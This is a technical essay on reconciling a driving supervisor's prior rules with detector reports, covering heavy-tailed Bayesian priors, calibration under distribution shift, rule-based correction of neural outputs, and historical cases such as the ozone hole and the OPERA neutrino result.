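The supervisor can attribute a gap of 6 metres entirely to one source or divide it between the two. With normal distributions, log-probability falls with the square of the error, so one error of 6 metres is about 8,000 times less probable than two errors of 3 metres. With two Cauchy distributions, the single large error is 2.7 times more probable than the two medium ones. If only one distribution is heavy-tailed, the supervisor attributes nearly the whole gap to that source.

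The rule and the camera are interchangeable in this calculation because Bayes' rule multiplies their two curves, so new evidence gets no automatic priority over prior knowledge. If the engineer swaps the curves' shapes, an estimate that was 0.35 metres from the barrier will instead be 0.35 metres from the camera's reported position.

When both distributions are Cauchy, the supervisor assigns equal probability to the barrier and the lane, and lower probability to the positions in between. The average is still 3 metres, so a supervisor that stored only the average would return to the compromise and lose the information that its sources disagree.

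### Why wider distributions are not enough

With normal distributions, giving the camera's errors a larger standard deviation reduces the weight of its report, but the estimate is still a compromise between the report and the rule. If the camera's standard deviation is 2 metres, the estimate of the driver's position always moves one fifth of the way towards the report. A report of 6 metres moves it to 1.2 metres, and an absurd report of 60 metres moves it to 12 metres. With the Cauchy error from the table, the report of 60 metres moves the estimate by only about 3 centimetres.

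The supervisor can also reject a very precise source when the disagreement is large, because the result then depends on the tails of the distributions more than on precision. Suppose the camera's errors follow a Cauchy distribution, with half of them smaller than 10 centimetres, while the rule keeps its normal distribution. If the camera reports 2 metres, the supervisor mostly believes it because it is precise, and gives a probability of nearly 80% that the driver is within half a metre of that position. If the camera reports 6 metres, the supervisor almost completely rejects the report.

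Pericchi and Pérez (2026), in *Limiting the Shrinkage for the Exceptional by Objective Robust Bayesian Analysis*, study the same effect in baseball. Early in the 1970 season, the average player in a group of 18 had a hit in 26.5% of attempts. Predicting 26.5% for everyone was far more accurate than using each player's own early record, so the group average was a good default. The usual Bayesian method combines the two by moving every player's early record 79% of the way towards the group average, on a transformed scale.

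Roberto Clemente was the exception. He had a hit in 40% of his first 45 attempts, and the method predicted 29% for the rest of the season, but the actual figure was 34.6%. A normal prior with a larger variance would have reduced the adjustment for all 18 players in the same proportion, including those for whom the method worked well. A double exponential prior, with its somewhat heavier tails, limits how far the method can move any player's estimate. With a Cauchy prior, the adjustment eventually shrinks as a player's record becomes more unusual.

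Pericchi and Pérez matched all three distributions so that the middle half of each covered the same range. For players near the group average, these heavy-tailed priors then gave estimates closer to that average than the normal prior did. A supervisor could apply a default quite firmly in ordinary cases and still defer to a trustworthy observation when it is extreme.

Heavy tails do not help much if the rule is also extremely overconfident. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2023) distinguishes priors centred far from the truth from priors that are closer but far too narrow. With a Student prior, a family that includes the Cauchy, the supervisor partly rejects a rule that is far from the truth. But as the prior narrows, it approaches a single point, and the supervisor again treats the rule as certain. Gagnon proposes a distribution whose tails stay at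 a constant height, which can resolve both kinds of conflict.

### Choosing the tails in advance

The designer's choice of tails determines in advance which source prevails in a large disagreement. If the camera's error has a heavy tail, the supervisor treats the camera's most surprising reports as faults. This protects against glitches but produces a false veto when a driver really is standing in the lane. If the rule has the heavy tail instead, the supervisor treats surprising cases as exceptions, so it recognises real anomalies but also accepts reports from a badly malfunctioning camera. Gagnon's analysis favours the data because it assumes that the data can be trusted, an assumption that is often unjustified for a supervisor.

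When the distributions for the report and the rule both have heavy tails, the supervisor leaves the decision open until it has more evidence. This seems the best choice if a second sensor can still distinguish between the two peaks before the car arrives.

The yes-or-no example contains a simpler version of the same choice. The camera's false-report rate of 1 in 1,000 measures how readily the supervisor will blame the camera, and the base rate of 1 in 100,000 measures how readily the supervisor will accept an exception to the rule. Because the first rate is 100 times larger, a single report isn't enough to override the rule. The designer can try to measure both of these rates, but tails are much harder to measure because extreme errors are rare by definition and a test may contain none. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution that the proofs cover fairly simple models and don't yet extend to the complex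 ones used in practice.

### Turning a confidence score into a likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule is only as useful as the reliability estimates that go into it. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, Singh (2026) tested this with a language-model agent that stores facts from conversations. On three ordinary conversations, Bayesian updating was no more accurate than keeping the latest statement. On a test with contradictory and outdated statements, where the system estimated each statement's reliability, Bayesian updating scored 100 and keeping the latest statement scored 67.

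A detector's confidence score is one possible source of such figures. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection in unfamiliar settings, describes a detector as calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Engineers usually calibrate a trained detector by adjusting its scores after comparing them with the correct answers on a separate set of images.

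Even a calibrated score is not a likelihood ratio, because it includes the base rate of the data used for calibration. Suppose an engineer calibrates a camera in a city where 1 in 10 encounters involves a pedestrian. A score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1, and dividing by the city's starting odds of 1 to 9 gives a likelihood ratio of 891. On the motorway, the same ratio gives a probability of only about 0.9%. This assumes that pedestrians and false alarms look much the same to the camera in both places.

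The reverse mistake is to count the rule twice. If the engineer calibrates the camera on motorway data, its scores already account for how rare pedestrians are there. Multiplying by the base rate again would make the supervisor's estimate of the probability of a pedestrian far too low.

Singh also found that a system that infers a statement's reliability from its wording is easy to fool. It gave a confidently phrased falsehood a reliability of 0.96. Singh's solution is to use the lower of the trust earned by the wording and the trust earned by the source. A supervisor could apply a similar limit, so that a low confidence score weakens a report but a high one never raises the report's ratio above what the engineer has measured for that detector.

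### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration often fails when conditions change, which is also when perception is likely to conflict with the rules. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cites a 2017 finding by Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks are often overconfident and that a simple correction called temperature scaling works well on familiar data. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues found that such corrections fall short on changed data, while ensembles, which combine several networks, perform better.

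*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on two driving detectors, one using cameras and one using lidar. It reported the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that were correct. On normal data, the best standard correction reduced this gap from 8.6 to 3.0 percentage points for the camera detector and from 15.5 to 1.9 for the lidar detector. On data corrupted to simulate problems such as bad weather, the same correction left gaps of 7.4 and 7.1 points, compared with 13.0 and 22.5 without correction.

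Their own method also measures how closely the detector's internal representation of an object resembles those of correct detections from training, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. This reduced the gaps on corrupted data only slightly, to 7.2 and 6.9 points. It helped more when they calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where the gap was 3.6 points, compared with 5.1 under the standard correction. Ensembles did not help even on normal data, partly because the boxes that different networks drew around small, crowded objects were hard to match.

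Satellite image models have a similar problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that temperature scaling barely changed one model's calibration error under heavy simulated cloud, from 0.400 to 0.403. The engineers had fitted the correction on clear images, so it contained no information about clouds.

Detectors can be underconfident in bad conditions as well as overconfident, so a supervisor can't simply discount their scores. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) fitted a model that estimates the probability that each detection is real. In fog, about 17% of the detections it rated near 9% were real. A supervisor that automatically discounted the camera's scores in fog would have made this error worse.

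Hit and false-report rates also depend on the confidence threshold at which the detector makes a report. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear-day images so that the detector would miss no more than 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate thresholds for night-time conditions met the target again but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. An engineer who changes the threshold therefore has to measure both rates again in each condition where the supervisor will use them.

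### Learning error rates without feedback

Measuring the rates normally requires somebody to check what was really there. This would take a very long time for pedestrians on motorways, because 10 million encounters would contain only about 100 pedestrians. The engineer can use the camera's hit rate from other roads, but only by assuming that it is the same on a motorway.

Another approach is to infer the detector's error rates from its reports. Berke, Belledonne and Jara-Ettinger (2020) did this with a program called MetaGen, described in *Learning a metacognition for object perception*. MetaGen assumes object permanence: the same objects remain in a scene while the detector looks at it several times. If a detector reports a cone in all three views of a scene, a cylinder in two and a sphere in one, the likeliest explanation may be that the scene contains only the cone and the cylinder. In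 that case, the detector missed the cylinder once and falsely reported the sphere once. MetaGen estimates the contents of the scenes and the detector's error rates together, and each estimate improves the other.

The researchers tested MetaGen on 35,000 simulated detectors. It correctly identified the contents of scenes 85.6% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a method that accepts any object reported in more than half the views. The advantage was much greater for unreliable detectors. At one noise level, MetaGen was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 19.2% for the simpler method.

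*MetaCOG* (Berke, Azerbayev and colleagues, 2021) tested a successor with three real detectors in computer-generated rooms. The program raised the detectors' accuracy from 54% to 72%, from 69% to 76% and from 16% to 32%. A version with fixed error rates reached only 56% and 58% with the first two, so learning the rates clearly helped there. With the third, the fixed version reached 31%, almost as high as the full program, perhaps because its rates happened to be close enough to that detector's real ones.

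MetaCOG assumes that false detections are independent of each other. A false detection that keeps recurring in the same place looks just like a permanent object, so the program could treat it as one and count the detections as correct. More views of the same scene would not correct this error.

The program also assigns zero probability to any scene in which an object appears or disappears. If someone carried a chair out of the room, the program would attribute the chair's absence to detector errors and lower its estimate of the detector's reliability. A supervisor that learned error rates while treating the motorway rule as certain would make the same kind of mistake, counting every true report of a pedestrian as false.

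This would hardly matter on an ordinary stretch of motorway, because true reports are rare there. But suppose the car often passes roadworks where people are on the carriageway in 1 in 100 encounters. The supervisor would then estimate the camera's false-report rate at about ten times its real value. The likelihood ratio for the camera's reports would fall from 950 to about 90, so the supervisor would give them less weight even on roads where the rule does not apply.

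## What happens when rules correct a detector's output

With Bayes' rule, the outcome of a conflict depends on how often the detector errs and how often the rule has exceptions. In many neurosymbolic systems, the designers instead decide in advance that the rules take priority, and the system changes the detector's labels until they satisfy the rules. This usually improves accuracy on benchmarks, but the benchmarks rarely contain cases in which a rule is wrong.

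### Conditioning on a hard rule

A detector that can attach several labels to a scene gives each one a probability. If the labels are independent, multiplying these gives the probability of any labelling, meaning any combination of labels present and absent. Conditioning on a hard rule gives zero probability to every labelling that breaks the rule and rescales the others so that they add up to 1. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, define it in a way that amounts to

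*P*(*y* given *κ*) = *P*(*y*) ÷ *P*(*κ*) if *y* obeys *κ*, and 0 otherwise

where *y* is a labelling, *κ* stands for the rules, and *P*(*κ*) is the total probability of all the labellings that obey them.

Suppose the supervisor knows that the car is on a motorway, and the camera's detector is 97% sure that a pedestrian is on the carriageway. The two possible labellings are "pedestrian" at 0.97 and "nobody" at 0.03. The motorway rule removes the first, and the second becomes 0.03 ÷ 0.03 = 1, so the supervisor is now 100% sure that nobody is there. It would have reached the same conclusion if the detector had been 99.9999% sure of the pedestrian. The only trace of the disagreement is *P*(*κ*), here 0.03, which the formula divides out. A supervisor could at least record this number, because a low value means that the detector's output fits the rules badly.

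If the detector also has to recognise the type of road, conditioning may change the road label instead. In the table, the detector assigns 97% confidence to the pedestrian and 90% to the motorway.

| Labelling | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, motorway | 0.873 | 0 |
| Pedestrian, other road | 0.097 | 0.76 |
| Nobody, motorway | 0.027 | 0.21 |
| Nobody, other road | 0.003 | 0.02 |

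The supervisor keeps the pedestrian detection and concludes that the road is not a motorway. If the detector had assigned 99% confidence to the motorway, the supervisor would have kept the motorway and rejected the pedestrian. The detector reported both, but the supervisor cannot accept both in either case.

Ledaguenel and colleagues prove that conditioning a detector's output on the rules never makes a correct answer wrong, provided the true labelling obeys the rules, which their definition of the task guarantees. Conditioning then removes only incorrect labellings, so if the correct one was already the most probable, it remains so. If the true labelling breaks a rule, conditioning removes it, so any correct answer becomes wrong.

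The experiments used handwritten digits and two sets of photographs, with networks of many sizes. The rule for the digits was that an image shows exactly one digit. For the photographs, labels had to follow a hierarchy, so anything labelled "crocodile" must also be labelled "reptile". An answer counted as correct only if every label was right. Conditioning significantly improved accuracy on all three datasets, though the gain shrank as the networks grew. An alternative that used the rules only as a penalty during training did worse, and its output could still break the rules. Because conditioning applies the rules only to the output, an engineer can also replace a rule without retraining the network.

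### Choosing which label to give up

When a detector labels one traffic light both red and green, the system has to choose which label to change. Giunchiglia and colleagues tested several ways of making this choice on their six video models. They scored the results by mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

The first method changed as few labels as possible. When "red" and "green" conflict, removing either counts as one change, so the method may well remove the correct one. It made all six models less accurate. The second method weighted each change by how well the model usually recognised that label, so it tended to change labels that the model often got wrong. It never reduced accuracy, but the gains were less than 0.2 points.

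Using the rules in training helped more. A penalty for breaking them raised one model's score from 30.78 to 31.78, and correcting its output as well added only 0.03, for a total of 31.81, the best result in the study. However, the penalty alone did not significantly reduce the number of predictions that broke the rules, and only correction guaranteed that none did. All these scores come from the best of several settings, so they may be slightly too high.

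The penalties help the supervisor choose between two labels, but they never allow a label to override a rule. If the motorway rule contradicts a single report and the supervisor takes the motorway as given, it can change only the report. The study could not measure how much harm this does, because all its human-checked labels satisfied the rules.

### Abductive learning

Abduction means reasoning from an observation to a possible explanation. In abductive learning, which Zhi-Hua Zhou proposed in 2019, a network labels the raw data and a reasoning program revises labels that don't fit a knowledge base. The network then trains on the revised labels.

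Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Abductive Learning*, illustrate this with handwritten sums. The network sees images of the digits and learns the correct total but not the correct digits. The knowledge base contains the rules of addition. If the network's reading gives the wrong total, the program collects every reading that gives the right one. It then picks the reading closest to the network's output:

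*z̄* = the labelling *z* in *S* that minimises 1 − *p*₁(*z*₁) × *p*₂(*z*₂) × … × *p*ₘ(*z*ₘ)

Here *S* is the set of labellings compatible with the knowledge base and the known total, and *p*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to label *z*ᵢ for image *i*. Minimising this expression selects the most probable labelling in *S*.

Suppose the total is 8 and the network reads "3" and "6". For the first image, it gives a probability of 0.6 to "3" and 0.3 to "2". For the second, it gives 0.5 to "6" and 0.4 to "5". The pair 3 + 5 scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and 2 + 6 scores 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If no other pair scores higher, the program keeps the "3" and changes the "6" to a "5".

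A supervisor on the road has no known total, so *S* would contain every labelling compatible with its rules. If the labels are independent, the program then chooses the same labelling as conditioning does. Like conditioning, it can't choose a labelling that breaks a rule. "A pedestrian on a motorway carriageway" breaks the motorway rule, so it isn't in *S*, and the program would choose something else even if the detector gave the pedestrian a probability of 1. *Adaptive Data-Knowledge Alignment in Genetic Perturbation Prediction* (2025) writes this restriction as a factor that is 0 for any output that doesn't follow from the knowledge base and the input.

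The training loop can make a mistake permanent. A pair of two-digit numbers can add up to 86 in 87 ways, and only one of them matches the images. If the program picks another, the network learns from false labels and becomes more likely to repeat them. Training the camera's detector this way, with the motorway rule in the knowledge base, would teach it to label real pedestrians on motorways as empty road. The detector might eventually stop reporting them, and the supervisor would no longer detect a conflict.

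### Abductive Reflection

To revise a long list of labels, the program must first work out which ones to replace. Earlier versions of abductive learning did this by trial and error. Jia, Han and colleagues (2025) say in *A Smooth Transition Between Induction and Deduction* that this search typically takes hundreds of rounds of logical reasoning for every run of the network. A Sudoku grid has 81 cells, so there are 2⁸¹ sets of cells that might be wrong.

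Hu, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Rectification of Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Inconsistencies by Abductive Reflection*, added a second output to the network, which marks the labels that probably conflict with the knowledge base. For each label *ŷ*ᵢ there is a mark *r*ᵢ, and the final label is

*ȳ*ᵢ = *ŷ*ᵢ if *r*ᵢ = 0, and *δ*(*ŷ*ᵢ) if *r*ᵢ = 1

where *δ* stands for abduction. The system keeps the unmarked labels and blanks out the marked ones, and a solver then fills the blanks so that the result obeys the rules. This takes one call to the solver, however long the list is.

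The network learns to place the marks without seeing the correct answers. Its reward depends on how much more consistent the labels become when the marked ones are removed. For Sudoku, the consistency score is one point for each row, column and 3 × 3 box without duplicates, plus ten if the whole grid obeys the rules. A penalty discourages the network from marking too many labels and leaving all the work to the solver.

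On ordinary Sudoku, where the input is digits, the system solved 97.4% of 1,000 test puzzles, while the same kind of network without the correction solved 55.6%. The solver alone solved 100%, in almost the same time (0.227 seconds against 0.217). With a different, much slower solver, adding the network cut the time from 106 seconds to 32.

Visual Sudoku is a better test because its digits are handwritten images, which the solver can't read. Feeding a digit reader's output straight into the solver gave the right solution for 67.8% of grids. The reader was 99.6% accurate on single digits, but at that rate it would read all 81 images in a grid correctly only about 72% of the time, and one misread digit can leave the solver with no solution. The next table compares three ways of finding the errors before running the solver.

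| How the system finds errors | Errors found | Grids solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the 20% of labels with the lowest confidence | 82.6% | 64.3% |
| Separate error-finding network, trained on synthetic data | 95.9% | 82.7% |
| Abductive Reflection | 99.0% | 93.5% |

The low score for confidence suggests that a detector's least confident labels are not necessarily the ones that break the rules, so a supervisor that treated only low-confidence labels as suspect would miss many contradictions. Abductive Reflection's 93.5% depended on training the digit reader in advance. Without that step, it solved 77.8% of the grids.

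Sudoku is an unusually favourable case. Its rules have no exceptions, and Hu and colleagues assume that any output that breaks the knowledge base contains an error. The rules are also so restrictive that the other cells usually determine a missing digit, so if the network flags a correct digit as an error, the solver will probably put it back.

If the network marks "pedestrian" as a likely error, the motorway rule allows only one replacement, "nobody there", whether the mark was right or wrong. If the network leaves the label unmarked, the solver finds no labelling that fits. That counts as a failure in Sudoku, but it might be the better outcome in a car, because the supervisor would at least have detected an unresolved conflict.

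### Rules that flag errors

Error detection and correction rules don't require the whole output to be consistent. A detection rule, like the error rules Leiva and colleagues used, deletes the detector's label if a certain condition holds. A correction rule replaces the label with another. People usually choose the possible conditions, and an algorithm then learns from data which ones are associated with errors.

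Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025), in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI*, worked out how these deletions affect precision (the share of detections that are right) and recall (the share of real objects that the detector finds). Their results can be written in terms of the original precision *P*, the original recall *R*, the share *v* of detections that the rule vetoes, and the share *w* of vetoed detections that were wrong.

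*change in precision* = [*v* ÷ (1 − *v*)] × [*w* − (1 − *P*)]

*loss of recall* = (1 − *w*) × *v* × *R* ÷ *P*

Neither formula assumes independence. Suppose a detector makes 1,000 detections with 90% precision and 80% recall. It finds 900 of 1,125 real objects and makes 100 false detections. A rule then vetoes 100 detections, 40 of them wrong and 60 right.

| | Before the vetoes | After the vetoes |
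|---|---|---|
| Correct detections | 900 | 840 |
| False detections | 100 | 60 |
| Real objects missed | 225 | 285 |
| Precision | 90% | 93.3% |
| Recall | 80% | 74.7% |

The formulas give the same result. Precision rose by (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.4 − 0.1), or 3.3 percentage points, even though most of the vetoes were false. Recall fell by 0.6 × 0.1 × (0.8 ÷ 0.9), or 5.3 points, and the F1 score fell from 0.847 to 0.830.

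The first formula is positive exactly when *w* is greater than 1 − *P*. Vetoes therefore raise precision if the vetoed detections are wrong more often than the detector's output as a whole, which here means more than 10% of the time. With 11 correct vetoes and 89 false ones, precision would still rise from 90% to 90.1%. If the detector had 99% precision, a rule could raise it with just over 1% of its vetoes correct. An increase in precision is therefore weak evidence that a rule is good.

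Deleting labels can never increase recall. A rule that deletes only false labels leaves recall unchanged, but deleting any correct label lowers it. Systems that learn these rules usually limit that loss, as Leiva and colleagues do with a setting for the expected reduction in recall.

Averages over all roads can hide the loss. Suppose the camera makes a million pedestrian reports on ordinary roads, 99% of them true, and the car also has 10 million encounters on motorways. At the rates in the running example, the motorway encounters produce about 10,000 false reports and 95 true ones. Vetoing all the motorway reports raises the camera's overall precision from 98% to 99%. If the camera finds 95% of pedestrians overall, the veto lowers its overall recall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, but lowers its recall on motorways from 95% to zero.

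A veto can appear to help even where the rule is usually wrong. At roadworks where people are on the carriageway in 1 in 100 encounters, about 91% of the camera's pedestrian reports would be true. That is below the 99% for ordinary roads, so vetoing the roadworks reports would again raise overall precision, although about nine in ten vetoes would discard a correct report. To find out whether the motorway rule is safe, an engineer has to measure recall separately on motorways and on the stretches where exceptions are common.

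### Why finding an error is easier than naming the right label

A rule that flags detections only has to pick out a group that is wrong more often than usual, but a rule that corrects them also has to identify a replacement class that is right often enough. Shakarian and colleagues prove that moving the flagged detections to a new class can't improve that class's precision unless the fraction that belong there is higher than the detector's original precision for the class.

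Suppose the detector had labelled all 100 vetoed detections "pedestrian" and was right about 60 of them. The other 40 might be 15 road signs, 10 reflections, 10 cyclists and 5 animals. "Road sign" is the best alternative, but relabelling all 100 as signs would be right in only 15 cases. If the detector had also made 500 sign reports with 90% precision, adding these 100 would reduce the precision for signs to 77.5%. "Pedestrian" is still the most probable label for a flagged detection, so the flag is a reason to trust the label less but doesn't provide a better one.

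Correction has had mixed results in real systems. Shakarian and colleagues report that it raised recall in an earlier study that used it to combine several models for predicting jumps in metal prices, but was less effective in another that sorted movement tracks into five classes. They suggest that the detector cannot distinguish some groups of inputs under the flagged condition, so the rule needs more information to tell them apart.

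On the motorway, the supervisor can easily correct the detector's output without anyone noticing. If it rejects the label "pedestrian", there could still be a cyclist, a deer or a fallen load on the road, or nothing. If the supervisor then concludes that the road is clear, it has replaced one label with another, and the new label also needs evidence.

A system can also redo an answer when a rule flags an error. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (2025) applied detection rules to mathematics problems. A small language model, Phi-3, wrote the answers, and a larger one, GPT-4o, redid any that the rules flagged. With all three groups of rules, only 48.8% of the flags were right, but accuracy was the highest, at 87.7%. With just one group, 76.1% of the flags were right and accuracy was 86.0%. False flags did little harm because the system redid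 the flagged answers instead of deleting them. They did add work, since the full set of rules sent back 38% of the answers, compared with 20% for the single group.

### When the rules are incomplete or wrong

Most of these gains come from tests in which the rules are correct and every test case obeys them. *CAffNet* (2026) describes a network whose architecture guarantees that its outputs satisfy a set of linear constraints. It cautions that the guarantee covers only the specified constraints, and doesn't ensure that they are complete or that conditions in use will match those in training. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) argues that learning with background knowledge produces a distribution over only the possible states of the world that satisfy that knowledge, so it can't help the network find the truth if the truth violates the knowledge.

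A few recent experiments have deliberately damaged the prior knowledge. *Informed Machine Learning with Knowledge Landmarks* (2026) uses numerical "landmarks", which give approximate outputs for regions of the input. Randomly moving the input regions made the model 4.9% worse on average at the highest level of damage. Deleting half the landmarks made it 13.7% worse, and shifting their outputs made it 19.4% worse. Even so, the model with shifted outputs beat one trained on data alone in 11 of 12 conditions.

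This is encouraging for knowledge that is roughly right, but the shifts were random, independent and zero on average, so some of the errors could offset others. The motorway rule's errors all go in the same direction, because it is wrong only when somebody is really there. Adding more rules of the same kind would not average those errors out.

*Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) tested soft rules, which make a labelling less probable without excluding it. Randomly deleting more and more of these rules in a digit-addition task gradually made the network worse at identifying the digits. The paper explains this with a proof that the resulting probabilities vary continuously under limited changes to the rules' weights.

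Unlike a hard rule, a soft rule allows a sufficiently confident detection to override it. In the motorway example, suppose a soft rule multiplies the probability of any labelling that breaks it by 1/1,000, after which the supervisor rescales as before. If the detector gives the pedestrian a probability of 97%, the supervisor lowers it to 3%. If the detector gives 99.99%, the supervisor lowers it only to 91%. This helps only if the detector's probabilities are well calibrated.

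In practice, soft rules may have only a small advantage over hard ones when the rules are sound. On a driving dataset, the soft rules gave an F1 score of 0.362 for the intermediate labels, compared with 0.336 for a hard version, a gap about as large as the variation reported for the hard version. Final output accuracy was nearly identical, at 0.768 and 0.767.

The digit-addition results also show that a correct final answer can be misleading. With all the soft rules in place, the F1 score was 0.988 for the sums and 0.498 for the digits. Without any soft rules, it was still 0.986 for the sums but only 0.222 for the digits. The network had learned to get the sums right while misreading most of the digits, another example of what Marconato and colleagues call a reasoning shortcut.

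Faulty rules can encourage such misreadings. *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* (2025) calls this the "program pitfall" and gives an example from a dataset about family relationships. The reasoning program had gaps, so the true relationships led to a wrong answer. A network trained with the program produced the false statement that Benjamin was the son of Timothy, from which the program derived the right answer. In a second system, a large general-purpose model that was not trained with the program identified the relationships correctly, so the final answer was wrong.

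The second result is more useful for a supervisor because a wrong answer derived from true reports points to a fault in the rules, which an engineer can look for. In the first system, the false report concealed the fault, so testing the final answers would not have revealed it.

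## How confident prior knowledge hides real anomalies

A faulty rule can go unnoticed for years if a system adjusts or discards the evidence against it. In a well-known example from atmospheric science, NASA scientists found very low ozone readings over Antarctica in satellite data in 1984, but had not yet presented them publicly when a British team announced the ozone loss in May 1985.

### The ozone hole

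*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives an account from inside NASA that differs from the popular one. In the popular version, NASA's software threw the low readings away as errors, and nobody at NASA knew about them until the British paper appeared.

The satellite measured ultraviolet light scattered back by the atmosphere, and software estimated how much ozone would produce those measurements. This calculation is unstable, so the software relied on 21 standard profiles of how ozone is typically distributed by height. Scientists had built them from earlier measurements, and the profiles' total ozone ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units. (At standard temperature and pressure, 300 units of pure ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick.) The software could not reliably process readings far outside this range, so it flagged them. Scientists also firmly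 expected industrial chemicals to reduce total ozone by only about 1% per decade.

In June 1984, NASA's team processed the data from the previous September and October, and the software rejected a large share of the Antarctic readings. The team noticed within hours. It first suspected the satellite, which was well past its one-year design life, but soon ruled this out. It then compared the satellite's readings with those from a trusted ground station at the South Pole, which were about twice as high and looked normal.

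*What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (Gavin Schmidt, 2017) explains that the station was wrong because its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument. When the station's readings for October 1984 arrived, they confirmed the low ozone. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December, five months before the British paper appeared.

In October 1983, Jonathan Shanklin of the British team had already written to NASA to ask whether satellites could confirm readings of about 200 units. But the letter went to a centre that did not manage the satellite instruments, and NASA had not yet processed that month's data.

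Some details remain in dispute. Gavin Schmidt gives the lower limit as 180 units and says processing began in August 1984. Joe Farman, who led the British team, recalled in an interview that NASA was flagging about 70% of the October data and nobody was looking at it. The December abstract is good evidence against his claim that nobody was looking.

Farman's description fits an earlier episode better. Kleespies (2015), in *Discovering the ozone hole*, remembers plotting where the software had failed on satellite data from 1970 and 1971. The software counted an ozone level below about 200 units as one type of failure, and the failures were mostly over Antarctica. Senior scientists discussed the plot for most of an hour at a 1978 meeting without reaching a conclusion. Bhartia and McPeters say it was unclear at the time whether such low values were real or measurement errors.

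### Keeping rejected reports and checking the confirmation

The team could recover the ozone hole because the software had flagged the readings instead of deleting them. The team extended the standard profiles below 200 units by extrapolation and processed the data again. The resulting maps were close to later ones made with better profiles. If the software had replaced every low reading with the nearest permitted value, it would have produced a plausible map with no sign of a problem. A supervisor that changes "pedestrian" to "nobody there" hides the conflict in the same way, so it should store the original report whenever it vetoes one. Somebody also has to follow up on the stored reports, as the 1978 meeting shows.

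The team had good reason to doubt the satellite and little reason to doubt the South Pole station, which was reliable and whose figures looked normal. But a faulty instrument can agree with expectations by accident, so a check that supports the rule needs testing too.

On the motorway, the equivalent is a second sensor that detects nobody after the camera has reported a pedestrian. If the second sensor is working, its negative reading lowers the probability of a pedestrian from about 0.9% to 0.1%. But if there is a 20% chance that the sensor is covered in mud and can't detect anyone, the same reading lowers the probability only to about 0.27%. The supervisor can reduce its uncertainty about the sensor by checking whether it still detects something that is certainly there, such as the crash barrier.

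### When the prior was right

Suspecting the instrument first is usually sensible. Gavin Schmidt says the first explanation for a large increase in anomalous data is almost always a faulty sensor. Sometimes that explanation is correct even when the data look overwhelming.

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment announced that neutrinos, particles that rarely interact with matter, appeared to have travelled faster than light. The neutrinos seemed to have covered the 730 kilometres from CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, to a detector in Italy about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. This contradicted relativity, and most physicists expected somebody to find a mistake.

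The measurement used more than 15,000 neutrinos and had a stated uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, so chance was not a plausible explanation. But OPERA had timed all the neutrinos with the same equipment. In early 2012, the team found a badly connected fibre-optic cable that had made the journey times look too short. Other detectors in the same laboratory detected no neutrinos travelling faster than light, and in June CERN announced that OPERA's corrected result agreed with them.

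Made-up figures show why the number of neutrinos mattered so little. Suppose a physicist had put the chance that neutrinos could be this fast at 1 in a million, and the chance of an unnoticed timing fault of this size at 1 in 100. The fault is then 10,000 times more probable. Timing more neutrinos with the same equipment is like taking more camera frames that contain the same reflection. It does not change that ratio, but a measurement with separate equipment can.

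The physicists who kept their belief in relativity were right, and OPERA was right to publish its result instead of discarding it. Much like OPERA, the NASA team kept the surprising data, looked for a fault and sought an independent measurement. But relativity deserved more trust than the prior about ozone, because it had held up through a century of experiments, while the expected ozone loss was a forecast about chemicals whose effects had barely begun to appear.

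### Learned priors in vision-language models

Experiments on vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, provide some rates for how often prior knowledge hides an anomaly. Two historical cases are too few to show this. A model's prior knowledge is spread across its learned weights, so nobody can read it as a list of rules. However, researchers can edit an image to contradict what the model has learned and see whether its answer follows the image or the prior knowledge.

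*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid et al., 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of images. One image in each pair shows something ordinary, such as a parrot with two legs. The other is identical except for the number of some part, so the parrot might have four legs. When asked to count that part, the models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, so the altered images were not hard to see.

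When the models were wrong about an altered image, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. If they had only been bad at counting, their mistakes would have been more evenly spread. They were also much more likely to give the usual number when a part was missing (64% to 67% of the time) than when there was an extra one (22% to 36%). Accuracy on altered images was 69% when the correct answer was two but only 20% when it was seven or more, so poor counting still explains some of the errors.

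Several changes helped, but none by much.

| Change | Average gain on altered images |
|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to count | 4.3 points |
| Warn the model that the numbers may be unrealistic | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering (four models) | 3.8 points |
| Increase the model's internal attention to the relevant parts (14 models) | 3.3 points |

Redirecting attention and blurring would be hard to use on the road because both require someone to mark the important part of the image first. Evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo et al., 2026) found that accuracy on similar counting tasks rose to about 40% as models reasoned for longer, then declined.

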